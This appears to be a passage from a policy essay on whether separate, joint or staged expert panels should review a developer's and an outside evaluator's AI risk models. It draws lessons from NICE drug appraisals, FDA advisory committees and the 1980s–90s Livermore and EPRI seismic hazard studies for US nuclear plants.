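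Confidentiality is a stronger argument for a small, carefully vetted panel than for two panels, unless the law or security clearance rules prevent any one group from seeing both sets of evidence. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, consulted 39 experts on the separate subject of the terms on which outsiders get access to AI systems.

### One panel as a single target

Anyone who wants a favourable verdict can try to influence who sits on the panel, who pays it or what it can see. *Assessing AI* (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2025) bases an inquiry's degree of independence partly on whether the company controls which of its systems the inquiry covers, what questions it may ask and how fully its findings are made public. With a single panel, any such influence affects the only verdict the decision-maker receives.

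Participants in the 2026 workshop discussed the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a large-scale precedent. The IPCC synthesises many independently developed models into one central assessment, which some participants found appealing for AI. They also noted that its reliance on consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer conservative estimates. Jackson and colleagues expect a similar body for AI to face similar pressure, given the commercial and geopolitical incentives of leading developers.

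If an interested party has a 20 per cent chance of swaying any given panel, independently of the others, then a joint review has a 20 per cent chance of producing a tainted final verdict. With two panels, the chance that both verdicts are tainted falls to 4 per cent, but the chance that at least one is tainted rises to 36 per cent.

This may not be much of an improvement, because the honest panel can do little under separate review. If the developer has won over the panel reviewing its risk model, the other panel cannot correct the mistake because it has not assessed that risk model. Its verdict on the evaluator's work may still alert the decision-maker, but nobody independent will have examined the developer's reasoning. Having two panels each review both risk models would protect against this, at roughly twice the cost. The assumption that the panels are independent also fails if the developer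 chooses and pays both.

Problems with access are harder to fix by adding panels. Bucknall and colleagues observe that evaluations happen under voluntary agreements, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can walk away. Shlegeris describes the dilemma this creates for assessors: if they make their best guess about what a developer has withheld, a developer with unusually bad practices gains by staying silent, but if they mark it down for silence, it can dismiss them as ill-informed. When AI Lab Watch gave Google a poor initial rating for security because the company had disclosed little, some people at Google DeepMind said they found the project less credible. Two panels that depend on the same developer for access both face this dilemma.

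There are more direct safeguards. OMB tells agencies to examine reviewers' investments, consulting work, employers and grants, and both OMB and EPA favour rotating reviewers. An agency may also let an outside organisation choose the reviewers or run the whole process. For highly influential assessments, the agency must publish the reviewers' names and affiliations, their report and its own response. Jackson and colleagues also suggest research into randomly assigning reviewers, which would make it harder for a developer to pick a panel with a reputation for leniency.

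### Independent reviewers without separate panels

Some participants at the same workshop made the proposal that comes closest to dividing the work between developers and outsiders. They wanted developers to supply at least the baseline risk models, which external evaluators would then validate, challenge or extend using independent information. Jackson and colleagues consider this division especially important when a risk model helps set a threshold, because the threshold's legitimacy depends partly on whether people see the process as independent and open to challenge. Participants also warned that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it. They suggested borrowing from independent verification and validation, an engineering practice in which people outside the development team check its work.

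The workshop's concern about conflicts of interest supports using independent reviewers, but it does not by itself require separate panels. A single panel would meet that concern if it had no ties to the developer or the evaluator, and using two panels would not be enough if both were made up of the developer's regular consultants. The proposal gives developers and evaluators different jobs and leaves open how many panels should review the results. An evaluator who extends the developer's baseline has to read it, and may adopt its framing and repeat its omissions before any panel meets. In return, the two risk models would share most of their terms and be easier to compare. Once the evaluator has produced its own version, it has a stake in the outcome and should not review either model.

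## The case for separate reviews followed by a joint one

Separate reviews should come first because once reviewers have read both risk models and heard what their colleagues think, nobody can find out what they would have said about one model alone. In a staged review, reviewers therefore record their separate verdicts before they meet as a joint panel, which must then explain any figure it changes.

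That last duty gives staged review an advantage over purely separate or purely joint review, because only staged review requires a panel both to respond to a rival analysis and to justify its earlier verdict.

### What the first verdicts must contain

Each first panel needs to record, for every term in the risk model, the figure it accepts, how far that figure could be wrong and which evidence it relied on. If it only calls the model "reasonable", the joint panel has nothing to compare. Suppose that in the water-utility example both first panels accept their team's figures, so the recorded totals are 0.0002 events a year for the developer and 0.02 for the evaluator. The joint panel then adopts the evaluator's figure for the added chance of success and the developer's figures for attackers and safeguards, which gives 0.002. That is ten times the developer's total because one term changed,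 and a tenth of the evaluator's because two terms changed, by factors of 2.5 and 4. The joint panel therefore needs to explain all three changes. The geometric mean of the two totals is also 0.002, so if the panel published only its total, readers couldn't tell whether it had chosen a figure for each term or averaged the totals.

A joint panel without earlier verdicts could also publish its figures term by term, but it could not show whether reviewers who had studied the developer's evidence on its own found it convincing. If the first panel already doubted the developer's 0.001, the joint panel's decision to change it mostly confirms that doubt, but if the first panel thought the figure well supported, the joint panel needs much better reasons for dropping it.

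Following separate reviews with a joint one also gives reviewers another chance to question a shared assumption, such as the ten attempts a year. If each panel independently has a 30 per cent chance of questioning it, the probability that at least one panel does is 0.3 with a single joint panel, $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$ with two separate panels, and $1 - 0.7^3 \approx 0.66$ with two separate panels followed by a joint one. The real gain would be smaller, because reviewers with similar training tend to miss the same things, and smaller still if the joint panel consists of the same people. But a doubt raised in one separate review would reach the joint panel, which can apply it to both risk models.

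### How NICE appraises a drug

Medicine has the nearest thing to a working example. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises on which treatments England's health service should pay for. It compares a new drug with current treatment by the extra cost of each extra quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a unit that combines length and quality of life so that a year in full health counts as one:

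$$\text{cost per QALY gained} = \frac{C_{\text{new}} - C_{\text{current}}}{Q_{\text{new}} - Q_{\text{current}}}$$

Here $C$ is the cost per patient and $Q$ is the number of QALYs per patient. Since April 2026, NICE has used a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, up from £20,000 to £30,000. Like the total in a risk model, the cost per QALY depends on assumptions as well as data, because most patients live long after the trials end.

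NICE's *Developing the guidance* sets out the procedure. For a single drug, the company has 56 days to submit its evidence, normally with an economic model that others can run. An independent academic team, called the external assessment group, then critiques the submission, asks the company for clarification and may alter the model to see how the result changes. The company checks the group's report for factual errors before a committee receives the report and the submission. Representatives of the company and the group answer the committee's questions but leave before it agrees its recommendation.

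The committee doesn't have to choose one side's model whole. *Approaches to modeling treatment sequencing in practice* reviews how 24 appraisals handled the order in which patients receive successive treatments. Committees accepted the company's approach as submitted in six appraisals, accepted it after changes in sixteen, and did not recommend the treatment in the other two.

If the committee's first verdict is unfavourable, NICE normally publishes it as draft guidance and allows 28 days for comments, after which the committee usually meets again. In both the draft and the final guidance, the committee states its preferred assumptions and, where appropriate, the highest cost per QALY it would accept. Anyone can compare the two documents to see which assumptions changed.

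The company can also see from the published assumptions what it has to do. It can offer a bigger discount, and if the new cost per QALY falls below the stated maximum, the committee's chair may decide that no further meeting is needed. A developer could respond to a panel in much the same way. If the joint panel in the worked example settles on 0.002 events a year and the limit is 0.001, the developer can pass by halving its safeguard failure rate from 0.1 to 0.05 and showing that it has done so.

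NICE has tested only the later part of a staged review, in which two parties commit to their positions in writing, one committee hears both, and the committee records a first verdict that it may have to revise. The assessment group usually reads the company's model before forming its own view, so it is exposed to the company's framing. No panel examines the group's report before the committee sees it.

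### Donanemab

The appraisal of donanemab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease made by Eli Lilly, went through this sequence several times. NICE's committee first considered it before the full terms of the drug's UK licence were available. NICE's *Draft guidance consultation* (2025), issued in February 2025, was a second unfavourable verdict. By the third meeting, the slides that NICE prepared for the committee had reduced the dispute to four assumptions, with the effect of changing each one in the assessment group's version of the model:

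| Disputed assumption | Lilly's response | Effect on cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| The drug's long-term effects | Kept its assumption and gave more evidence | More than £10,000 |
| Carers' quality of life | Kept its assumption and gave more evidence | More than £10,000 |
| Patients' starting proportions in the model | Changed its assumption | Moderate |
| Cost of giving the drug by infusion | Kept its assumption and gave more arguments | More than £10,000 |

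Each of the three large items could change the result by more than the width of NICE's threshold range. The table is also a good example of what a joint panel on AI risk could publish. It shows where the parties still disagree, who has changed position and how much each point affects the result, and readers can follow it without access to the underlying model.

Disagreement continued after the third meeting. Pulse's *NICE says another no to Alzheimer's drugs in final draft guidance* reports that the committee reviewed the new evidence and still found the benefits too small to justify the cost. The committee gave its reasons in NICE's *Final draft guidance* (June 2025), and Lilly appealed, partly on the question of carers. The committee had noted that many of the things carers said affected their daily lives might not be directly related to their health. According to NICE's *Appeal decision*,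 Lilly's representative answered that NICE's manual allows health-related quality of life to count towards QALYs, and that the standard questionnaire includes mental health.

Lilly could make that argument because the committee had written down its reason. In March 2026, *NICE To Reassess English Funding Rejections Of Leqembi And Kisunla* (Brizmohun, 2026) reported that appeals had succeeded and that NICE would reassess donanemab, sold as Kisunla, and a similar drug. In a statement quoted in Newswav's *NHS watchdog to review evidence on two pioneering Alzheimer's drugs*, NICE promised a further opportunity to submit information on the uncertainties the appeal panel had identified. An appraisal whose first consultation was in 2024 was therefore open again in 2026.

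An older appraisal shows how much one assumption can change a cost estimate. *What is the evidence from past National Institute of Health and Care Excellence ...* (Carroll, Houten and colleagues, 2017) describes the appraisal of aripiprazole for teenagers with schizophrenia. The company estimated that the drug cost £6,200 per QALY compared with olanzapine. The committee thought the proper comparison was with risperidone, for which the assessment group had calculated much higher figures. The final figures for first-line use were above £30,000, at least 4.8 times the company's, and the committee restricted first-line use to patients who could not take risperidone. Both parties could have done their sums correctly, because they were comparing the drug with different alternatives, and the committee had to decide which comparison mattered.

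### When the assessment group builds its own model

For appraisals that cover several medicines at once, and for devices and other health technology, the assessment group produces its own analysis as well as criticism. It writes a protocol based on NICE's scope, reviews the published research, gathers data from the companies and advice from experts, and builds its own model of patients' outcomes and costs. Drug companies may still submit evidence for these appraisals but do not have to.

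This arrangement is closer to the case of an external evaluator with its own risk model. The group starts from NICE's question instead of the company's answer, so it has less reason to divide up the problem the way the company did. The common scope also makes the two models less likely to disagree only because they address different questions. A decision-maker on AI could get the same benefit by fixing the period, the types of attacker and the form of release before either team starts work.

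This approach takes more time and duplicates effort. Companies have 84 days to submit evidence in these appraisals, compared with 56 for a single drug, and the group has to build its own model when it could otherwise have used the manufacturer's. But when NICE introduced the single-drug procedure in 2005, critics worried that relying on the manufacturer's model would make its guidance less robust.

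An outside team may also conclude that it should not produce a total. iMTA (2025), a Dutch health-economics institute, advises that a group may prefer not to set its own central estimate when the evidence cannot resolve most of the uncertainties, because the result would be unreliable and could mislead. The group should still test different assumptions and report how much they matter. External evaluators of AI systems will often face this problem, particularly when estimating the number of attackers. A staged review should let them leave a term without an estimate and should not count the omission as agreement with the developer.

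NICE also combines confidential figures. A company may not see the confidential discounts on other firms' medicines, so it includes an empty discount field for each medicine in its economic model. The assessment group, which knows the discounts, enters them and reports the results to the committee in a confidential appendix. *Confidential Prices in NICE Health Technology Assessment* adds that NICE gives companies their results within ranges £10,000 wide, which indicates where they stand without revealing a rival's price. Similarly, a developer could leave a field in its risk model for the results of the evaluator's private tests, and only the joint panel would fill it in. Outsiders would see less detail, as they do at NICE, which sometimes publishes only whether the cost per QALY is above or below an acceptable level.

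### Two briefings at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a simpler version of the joint stage. Before deciding on a drug, it can ask an advisory committee of outside experts for a recommendation. The committee receives one briefing document from the company and another from FDA staff, who have examined the company's data themselves. It questions both sides in public and usually votes.

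The FDA is less neutral in this arrangement than NICE, because its staff write one of the briefings and it also makes the decision. Its committees also leave a less detailed record. They typically vote on the FDA's questions and then explain their votes, whereas NICE's committee states its preferred assumptions. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* notes the concern that a yes-or-no vote may not capture what members discussed or how uncertain they were. A vote on whether an AI system is "safe enough" would have the same weakness, because members could vote the same way while disagreeing about every term in the risk models.

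Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 meetings held from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's action matched the committee's vote in 262 of the 298 cases they could compare (88 per cent). They note that the committees may have persuaded the FDA, predicted what it would do anyway, or been organised by the FDA to favour the decision it wanted. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that the joint stage improved any decision.

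Committees voted against 60 new drugs without later reversing themselves, and the FDA had approved 20 of those by November 2022. Many of these approvals came years after the vote, when better evidence may have been available, but the FDA usually did not reconvene the committee. Committees voted a second time on only eight drugs, all of which the FDA approved. In six of those cases, the committee changed its vote from no to yes. Where the committee did not meet again, its last recorded vote was still a no, and its members never got to say whether the new evidence answered their objections. A staged review of an AI system would have the same gap if the developer changed its safeguards after the joint verdict and the panel was not reconvened.

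### Delay, cost and leaning to one side

Each extra stage takes time. NICE usually issues draft guidance within 21 days of a committee meeting and then allows 28 days for comments, so an unfavourable first verdict can add about seven weeks before the second meeting. NICE's *July 2025 confirmed minutes* (2025) record a plan to get medicines to patients three to six months faster. At the FDA, the number of committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, and Daval and colleagues suggest that the time and effort of preparing them may be one reason. A decision-maker allowed to skip the joint stage of an AI review could well do so more often as deadlines tighten.

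NICE has shortcuts for some low-risk appraisals, in which a few committee members can decide without a full meeting. An AI review could likewise omit the joint stage when both first verdicts put the AI system's risk well below the limit. The developer's own risk estimate would be a poor reason to omit it. NICE once proposed a fast track for drugs whose manufacturers claimed a cost below £10,000 per QALY. Carroll, Houten and colleagues reviewed 26 appraisals from 2009 to 2016 that would have met that condition. In seven of them, the committee initially refused the drug because it found both the company's and the assessment group's analyses inadequate. After further work, NICE recommended four of the seven drugs in full and three only for narrower groups of patients.

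Those cases are relevant to the worry that a joint panel will feel obliged to choose between two flawed risk models. The committee rejected both analyses and asked for new ones, which it could do because the first verdict did not have to be final.

Outside reviewers tend to reach less favourable results than manufacturers. *Appraisals by Health Technology Assessment Agencies of Economic Evaluations* reports that companies submitting cancer drugs to NICE claimed an average gain of 1.17 QALYs per patient, while the reanalyses, which were available for fewer drugs, put it at 0.68. For a drug with an extra cost of £35,000 (an invented figure), the first gain implies about £30,000 per QALY and the second about £51,000. *Comparing Manufacturer Submitted and Pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review Reanalysed Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios* covers 73 uses of cancer drugs in Canada. The manufacturers'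 figures averaged about 134,000 dollars per QALY, while the reviewers' low and high estimates averaged about 166,000 and 365,000. Only 19 of the manufacturers' figures fell within the reviewers' range.

NICE's committees sometimes side with the outside reviewers. Carroll, Houten and colleagues also examined five appraisals in which the company claimed a cost of £10,000 to £15,000 per QALY. In three of them, the committee preferred a higher figure from the assessment group's analyses. Five cases are too few to establish a general tendency, and siding with the group does not by itself show bias. The committees may have done so because the companies' estimates were too optimistic, or because they trusted academics more than companies. NICE still recommended all five drugs, and it now recommends 91 per cent of the medicines it evaluates.

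Full staged review would help to separate those two explanations. At NICE, the assessment group both critiques the company's work and produces the rival figures, but nobody without a stake critiques the group's work in the same way. If separate panels had examined the developer's and the external evaluator's risk models equally closely, a joint panel that leaned towards the evaluator could cite a review that justified doing so.

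### Whether the joint stage undoes the independence

One objection to staged review is that the decision-maker will act on the joint panel's verdict because it comes last. A forceful member can dominate that panel, and a lobbyist can concentrate on it, whatever the first panels wrote. The first verdicts may not be fully independent either, because reviewers who expect a joint stage could record a more extreme figure than they believe, to leave room for bargaining. Having committed themselves in writing, they may also defend their first verdict out of pride. Appointing new members to the joint panel would avoid the problem of pride, but they would have to learn both risk models from the beginning.

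Defenders of staging can reply that the first verdicts stay on file, so any loss of independence is at least visible. Some evidence supports this. Carroll, Houten and colleagues could follow the seven initial refusals from the committee's first document to its last because NICE had published both. For the four drugs that NICE went on to recommend in full, almost all the final figures were between £10,000 and £30,000 per QALY, although the companies' own figures had all met the £10,000 condition. The researchers could attribute the rise to extra analyses the committee had requested. They could not have learned this from the figures alone, since a committee may also change its position because one side is persistent.

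The record therefore needs to include reasons specific enough to check. Suppose the second panel accepted the evaluator's safeguard failure rate of 0.4 and the joint panel lowers it to 0.1. If the joint panel explains that the evaluator's testers needed two weeks to get past the safeguards, and that the developer's records show it banning accounts that try to do so within a day, the decision-maker can ask to see those records. If the joint panel says only that its members came to agree after discussion, the decision-maker still has the 0.4 and can ask what was wrong with it.

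## What comparing two seismic risk models revealed

In 1982 the US Geological Survey wrote to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, about earthquakes in the eastern United States. The Survey had been reconsidering how likely another major earthquake like the one in Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 was, there or elsewhere along the coast. The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to estimate the hazard at all 69 plant sites then operating east of the Rocky Mountains. According to Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (1994), the NRC also recommended that the nuclear industry make an independent estimate, partly to have something to compare with Livermore's. A consortium of power companies gave that job to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which covered 56 of the sites.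 The NRC therefore had one estimate from a laboratory working for it and another from the industry it regulated, much as a decision-maker on AI might have risk models from an external evaluator and a developer.

Both teams used probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, which estimates how many times a year the shaking at a site will exceed a given strength $a$. In simplified form,

$$\text{exceedances a year} = \sum_i N_i \times P_i(\text{shaking} > a)$$

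Here $N_i$ is the yearly number of earthquakes of a given size in a given area, and $P_i$ is the chance that one of them shakes the site harder than $a$. This is only part of a risk model, because it leaves out what the shaking would do to the plant.

Strong earthquakes are rare in the east, so both teams relied heavily on expert judgement for $N_i$ and $P_i$. They consulted their experts in different ways, which NRC's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012) describes in detail:

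| | Livermore | EPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Where and how often earthquakes occur | 11 individual experts | Six teams, each with a seismologist, a geologist and a geophysicist |
| How strongly they shake a site | 5 individual experts | Project staff, who combined several models |
| Data | Whatever each expert asked for | One database for everyone |
| Contact among experts | No workshops, and no encouragement to compare views | Workshops on data and competing hypotheses |

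There was little sign that these differences would matter until officials compared the results. The two studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order but gave very different hazard values. Livermore's values were consistently higher, and the mean estimates differed by orders of magnitude in places.

### Why the means were so far apart

*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) points out that mainly the mean curves diverged. The medians were much closer. When estimates span several orders of magnitude, their mean depends mostly on the highest ones.

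Suppose that five experts estimate how often a certain level of shaking will occur. Four say once in 100,000 years and the fifth says once in 1,000. The median is once in 100,000 years, and it would stay there however high the fifth expert went. The mean is

$$\frac{4 \times 0.00001 + 0.001}{5} \approx 0.0002$$

or about once in 5,000 years, some 20 times the median. If the fifth expert were equally extreme in the other direction and said once in ten million years, the mean would fall by only a fifth.

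A wide spread raises the mean even when nobody is an outlier. If the estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in natural logarithms, then

$$\text{mean} = \text{median} \times e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

When the 85th percentile is three times the median, the mean is about 1.75 times the median, and when the 85th percentile is ten times the median, the mean is almost 12 times the median. Two teams could therefore agree exactly on the median and still report means that differ nearly sevenfold, because one is less certain. In Sobel's tables, the median estimate for shaking at about half the acceleration of gravity at the Arkansas plant is 2.3 in a million a year and the mean is 13.7 in a million, even after Livermore had narrowed its uncertainties.

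The mean can be correct even when high estimates pull it up. If the fifth expert has a one-in-five chance of being right, 0.0002 is the correct expected frequency. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected frequency is about 0.00002. Disagreement about the mean is therefore largely about how much weight an extreme view deserves. One of Livermore's five ground-motion experts gave assessments well outside the range of the other four. The Department of Energy's *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11 1991* (1992) records concern that this person's input could dominate the upper end of Livermore's results. It also raises the possibility that EPRI, which had chosen only three ground-motion models, had understated its uncertainty.

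The Department of Energy, which runs nuclear facilities, needed a hazard estimate before anyone had settled the disagreement between the two studies. *An Interim Recommendation for DOE Use*, part of a 1992 standard, gave it a procedure for combining them. It relies mainly on the medians, as the more consistent part of both studies, and adds a factor to allow for the gap between a median and a mean. This is more careful than averaging the two means, but the department was still acting without knowing why the studies differed. Meanwhile, the NRC began a programme in 1991 to check that existing plants had enough safety margin against the revised hazard estimates.

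### Finding the cause

The NRC had already paid for a comparison, *Seismic Hazard Characterization of the Eastern United States* (1987). Bernreuter, Mensing and Savy carried it out at Livermore, so members of one rival team were explaining how their own work differed from the other's. A National Research Council panel later summarised the reasons they gave for the difference. The teams had set different minimum sizes for the earthquakes they counted and used different models of ground motion, and Livermore, unlike EPRI, had corrected for local soil and rock conditions.

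The panel observed that this explained how the two teams reached different answers, but not why competent analysts with much the same data had chosen such different inputs. A term-by-term comparison like the one in the water-utility example can be expected to give this kind of result.

The deeper explanation came from Livermore's later work on how it questioned its experts. Seismologists describe the number of earthquakes $N$ at each magnitude $m$ with a straight line:

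$$\log_{10} N = a - bm$$

In the 1980s, Livermore sent its experts questionnaires asking for $a$ and $b$ in each area, with an uncertainty for each. But the two numbers are linked. Small earthquakes are common enough to count, so any plausible line has to pass near a known point, and a steeper line has to start higher. If $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ are the uncertainties and $\rho$ is the correlation between $a$ and $b$, the uncertainty in $\log_{10} N$ is

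$$\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + m^2\sigma_b^2 - 2m\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_b}$$

If $\sigma_a$ is 0.4 and $\sigma_b$ is 0.1 (invented values), a correlation of 0.9 makes the number of magnitude-7 earthquakes uncertain by a factor of about 2.4 in either direction. With no correlation, the factor is 6.4. Leaving out the correlation therefore allows many lines that no expert would draw, some of which predict far too many large earthquakes. Those lines raise the mean a great deal because the mean is sensitive to very high values.

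In 1992 and 1993 Livermore questioned its experts again, this time in individual interviews. It showed them curves based on recorded earthquakes and asked how many earthquakes they expected at two magnitudes, with upper and lower bounds. Every expert's uncertainty shrank at all magnitudes, although their preferred values hardly changed. For shaking at a fifth of the acceleration of gravity, the new earthquake rates alone cut the mean hazard by a factor of 5. Livermore also held a workshop for its ground-motion experts, interviewed them and combined their estimates into one model, which cut the mean by a further factor of 1 to 10, depending on the site. Overall, the mean fell by a factor of 5 to 30.

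Most of this came from asking the experts in a better way. They had not abandoned their best guesses about how often earthquakes occur, so a table of both teams' best guesses would not have exposed the problem. The 1987 comparison put the models side by side, but the three causes it identified, at least as the National Research Council panel lists them, do not include the uncertainty in earthquake rates, which made a difference of a factor of five. A panel comparing an AI developer's risk model with an evaluator's would need to see how each team had collected its experts' judgements and turned them into a range, as well as the figures themselves.

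### How much the comparison achieved

Accounts differ on how much the revision reduced the disagreement. The National Research Council panel wrote that the differences in the means had shrunk from orders of magnitude to small factors, which it considered satisfactory given the many uncertainties. Budnitz and colleagues wrote that no completely satisfactory explanation had emerged. According to the NRC guidelines, Livermore's means stayed systematically higher at frequencies between one in 10,000 and one in a million a year, the range that usually contributes most to the seismic risk of nuclear plants. These statements are compatible if the remaining differences were small but all in the same direction. Even a small difference would matter to a regulator whose limit lay between the two estimates.

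The accounts also differ on what prompted the revision. According to the NRC's 2012 account, the discrepancy led officials to investigate its causes, and the problem with $a$ and $b$ then drove the formal update. Sobel, writing at the time, traces the update to insights from Livermore's work at Department of Energy sites and states that it did not examine the differences from EPRI's estimates. The gap had caused concern for years by then, so it probably played some part. But the people who had built the model found the fault themselves, working with their own experts, and no panel had to choose between the studies first.

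Livermore held its workshop on questioning experts in May 1992 and interviewed the ground-motion experts that August. The Department of Energy's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992) already shows much lower draft results for the Savannah River Site, one of the department's own facilities. When Livermore presented preliminary results for the nuclear plants at a public meeting in March 1993, the jointly sponsored committee meant to reconcile the two studies was only just forming. The episode is therefore good evidence for commissioning a second estimate and comparing it with the first, but much weaker evidence for a joint panel.

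Five years passed between the 1987 comparison and the new interviews, and a joint panel might have found the cause sooner. It could have asked both teams how they had questioned their experts, and the difference between questionnaires and workshops would have been an obvious thing to examine first. This is a guess, because nobody tried a joint panel.

Stopping once the numbers agree is also risky. Livermore's revision brought the higher estimate down towards the lower one, but both could still have contained a shared error, like the ten attempts a year in the water-utility example. The correction favoured the industry, because the outside team's figures had been inflated. In drug appraisal, by contrast, committees have sometimes preferred the outside reviewers' less favourable figures to the company's.

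### The joint committee

The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) had seven members, was chaired by Robert Budnitz, and was sponsored by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI. Some sponsors and participants originally wanted it to resolve the differences between the two studies. The committee read both closely but declined to decide which was correct or to search for past errors, and focused on how to do such studies better. Budnitz and colleagues present this as a choice to look forward, while the National Research Council panel gives the more practical reason that Livermore had by then largely solved the original problem.

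SSHAC concluded that studies disagreed mainly because of their procedures and less because of the earth science. For example, it noticed that experts who never met could differ because they had unknowingly made different assumptions, and that some had received too little feedback on what their answers implied for the final result. It recommended giving experts distinct roles. A proponent argues for a position, and an evaluator weighs all the positions in the field, including those of colleagues. An integrator then describes the range of views that the evidence can support and how much credibility each deserves. The same person may take different roles at different stages, as long as everyone knows which role applies. Experts do not have to agree on a single answer.

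The committee set out four levels of study. At the first three, an integrator (one person or a small team) gathers and weighs the evidence. At the fourth, a panel of experts debates it under a facilitator, who also combines their judgements. SSHAC thought that most technical issues did not need a panel. At every level, somebody has to take intellectual ownership of the result, which means being able to explain and defend each choice.

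An expert could receive less weight if their view remained far from the others' after discussion and lacked good support in logic or data. The sponsors strongly supported this, because under rigid equal weighting one person could determine the whole result. The NRC's guidelines warn against using the rule to exclude a view merely because someone dislikes its consequences. This distinction is hard to make when data are limited, because an expert who correctly foresees a rare danger may have little more evidence than one who is mistaken.

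SSHAC wanted experts to challenge one another, whereas in classical expert elicitation they stay independent and an analyst combines their answers afterwards. This favours having experts judge together, but only within a team producing a single estimate. The committee was not asked whether one panel should review two finished models, and its remedy for conflicting studies was to make each new study more thorough.

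*Comparison of the PSHA results of the 1993-EUS-update and the 1998-TIP studies* (2001) reports on a trial of the method at two nuclear sites. Discussion greatly reduced "artificial disagreements" among experts, the paper's term for those caused by misunderstandings. At one of the sites, Watts Bar in Tennessee, the trial's mean hazard for strong shaking still differed by a factor of six from Livermore's 1993 estimate. When the analysts used the same ground-motion model for both, the difference fell to a factor of about two. The trial had also added a zone of earthquakes in eastern Tennessee. The differences that remained after the better procedure were substantive scientific ones, which a reader could now trace to particular choices.

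### Review at arm's length

The NRC wanted the National Research Council panel to comment while SSHAC was still working, to catch any serious flaws before the report was complete. The panel worried that it would become too involved to judge the finished work objectively, so the NRC and the panel settled on what the panel called "arms-length" interaction. The panel met SSHAC three times in 1993 and 1994, and one of its members attended other SSHAC meetings as an observer. After the first meeting, the panel decided that it needed two more members, including a specialist in decision science and expert opinion. In March 1995, the panel sent its main criticisms of the draft to the NRC in a formal letter, which the NRC passed on to SSHAC.

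In its final assessment in the National Research Council report, the panel liked the idea of a facilitator and was impressed by SSHAC's two ground-motion workshops. But it thought the full procedure was costly, found some of the statistics more sophisticated than the data warranted, and doubted that experts could assess the views of a whole scientific community.

SSHAC acted on only some of the panel's early comments. In response to the letter, it narrowed the range of facilities for which it recommended its full method. The panel had also urged SSHAC to document how it had drawn its lessons from earlier studies, but the final report did not include those details. The panel could say so publicly because it had remained separate from SSHAC. A joint panel on AI risk could use the same arrangement, with a separate group that comments on its draft in writing and later publishes a verdict on the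 finished review.

The NRC's guidelines for later studies involve peer reviewers more closely. The review panel follows a project from the start and reports in writing after each workshop. Its reports should reflect the whole panel's view, and the guidelines recommend every effort to avoid ending with a minority opinion. This gives decision-makers a clearer message, but they may never learn that one reviewer had serious doubts.

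### One shared model

From April 2008 to December 2011, EPRI, the Department of Energy and the NRC sponsored a single new model of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States. The team followed SSHAC's third level and tested the model at seven demonstration sites. According to Power Magazine, the data included earthquakes from 1568 to 2008. Occupational Health & Safety's *Seismic Study to Aid Some Nuclear Plants' Hazard Reviews* (2012) reports that the sponsors released the model on 31 January 2012 and that it replaced the source models government and industry had used since the late 1980s. The NRC asked plants to use it in reassessing their hazard. The model covers the first term of the equation, where and how often earthquakes occur, and a separate project dealt with ground motion.

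A shared model prevents two nearby plants from getting different hazard values just because their owners chose different source models. It lets the regulator and a plant owner concentrate on the site itself, and it pools the cost of a study that took almost four years. The approach is also used outside the United States. NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) draws on experience with the SSHAC process in five other countries, including Japan and Switzerland.

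Consistency is easier to demonstrate than accuracy, however. The NRC acknowledged in its 2012 guidelines that no one can realistically prove a study has captured the full range of defensible views, so confidence has to come from the rigour of the process and the peer reviewers' approval. If that process is flawed, as Livermore's questionnaires were, the flaw is harder to notice with a single shared model because there is no second model whose results might differ. NRC staff also took part in the project, which makes it harder for the NRC to examine the result as an outsider.

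There is no sign that the industry used its sponsorship to get a lower estimate. The NRC expected the new model to show a higher likelihood of a given level of shaking than the earlier models had. But this is only one observation, and nobody knows what a separate study by the regulator would have found.

The Geological Survey, which sponsored neither the two original studies nor the shared model, twice warned that earlier estimates might be too low. Its 1982 letter led to the first studies. In 2004 its preliminary work raised the estimated hazard again, as the NRC's *Issue 199* explains. The NRC's reference figure for the yearly probability of shaking stronger than a plant's design allows for was 1 in 100,000, based on 29 sites. The Survey's new results put the figure at about 6 or 7 in 100,000, mainly because ground-motion modelling had improved. The NRC's own assessment in 2010 found that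 the probability at some plants was still low but higher than earlier estimates. In March 2011 the NRC named 27 reactors for priority review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Design and Seismic Safety Considerations* (2011).

New science accounts for much of that increase, and a regulator that kept its own model up to date might have found it without outside help. Even so, the Survey's work gave the NRC a reason to look again at plants it had already licensed. The Survey still maintains a national hazard model, updated in 2023, so American regulators still have an independent estimate to compare with the shared model of 2012.

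## What experiments show about judging together and apart

The cases for joint and for separate review both depend on claims about how people judge. Experimenters have tested several of these claims, though apparently never on risk models. Participants priced stereos, made hypothetical decisions about hiring programmers, heard chatbots argue about COVID-19, and refereed conference papers. All of these tasks differ from expert review of the risk of a rare catastrophe, some much more than others.

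### Rating options side by side and alone

People can prefer one of two options when they see them together and the other when they see each alone. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews experiments that show this. In one, participants imagined hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 programs in KY and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Participants who saw both candidates offered the more experienced one a higher salary, on average $33,200 compared with $31,200. Among participants who saw only one candidate, the average offer was $26,800 for the more experienced one and $32,700 for the one with higher grades.

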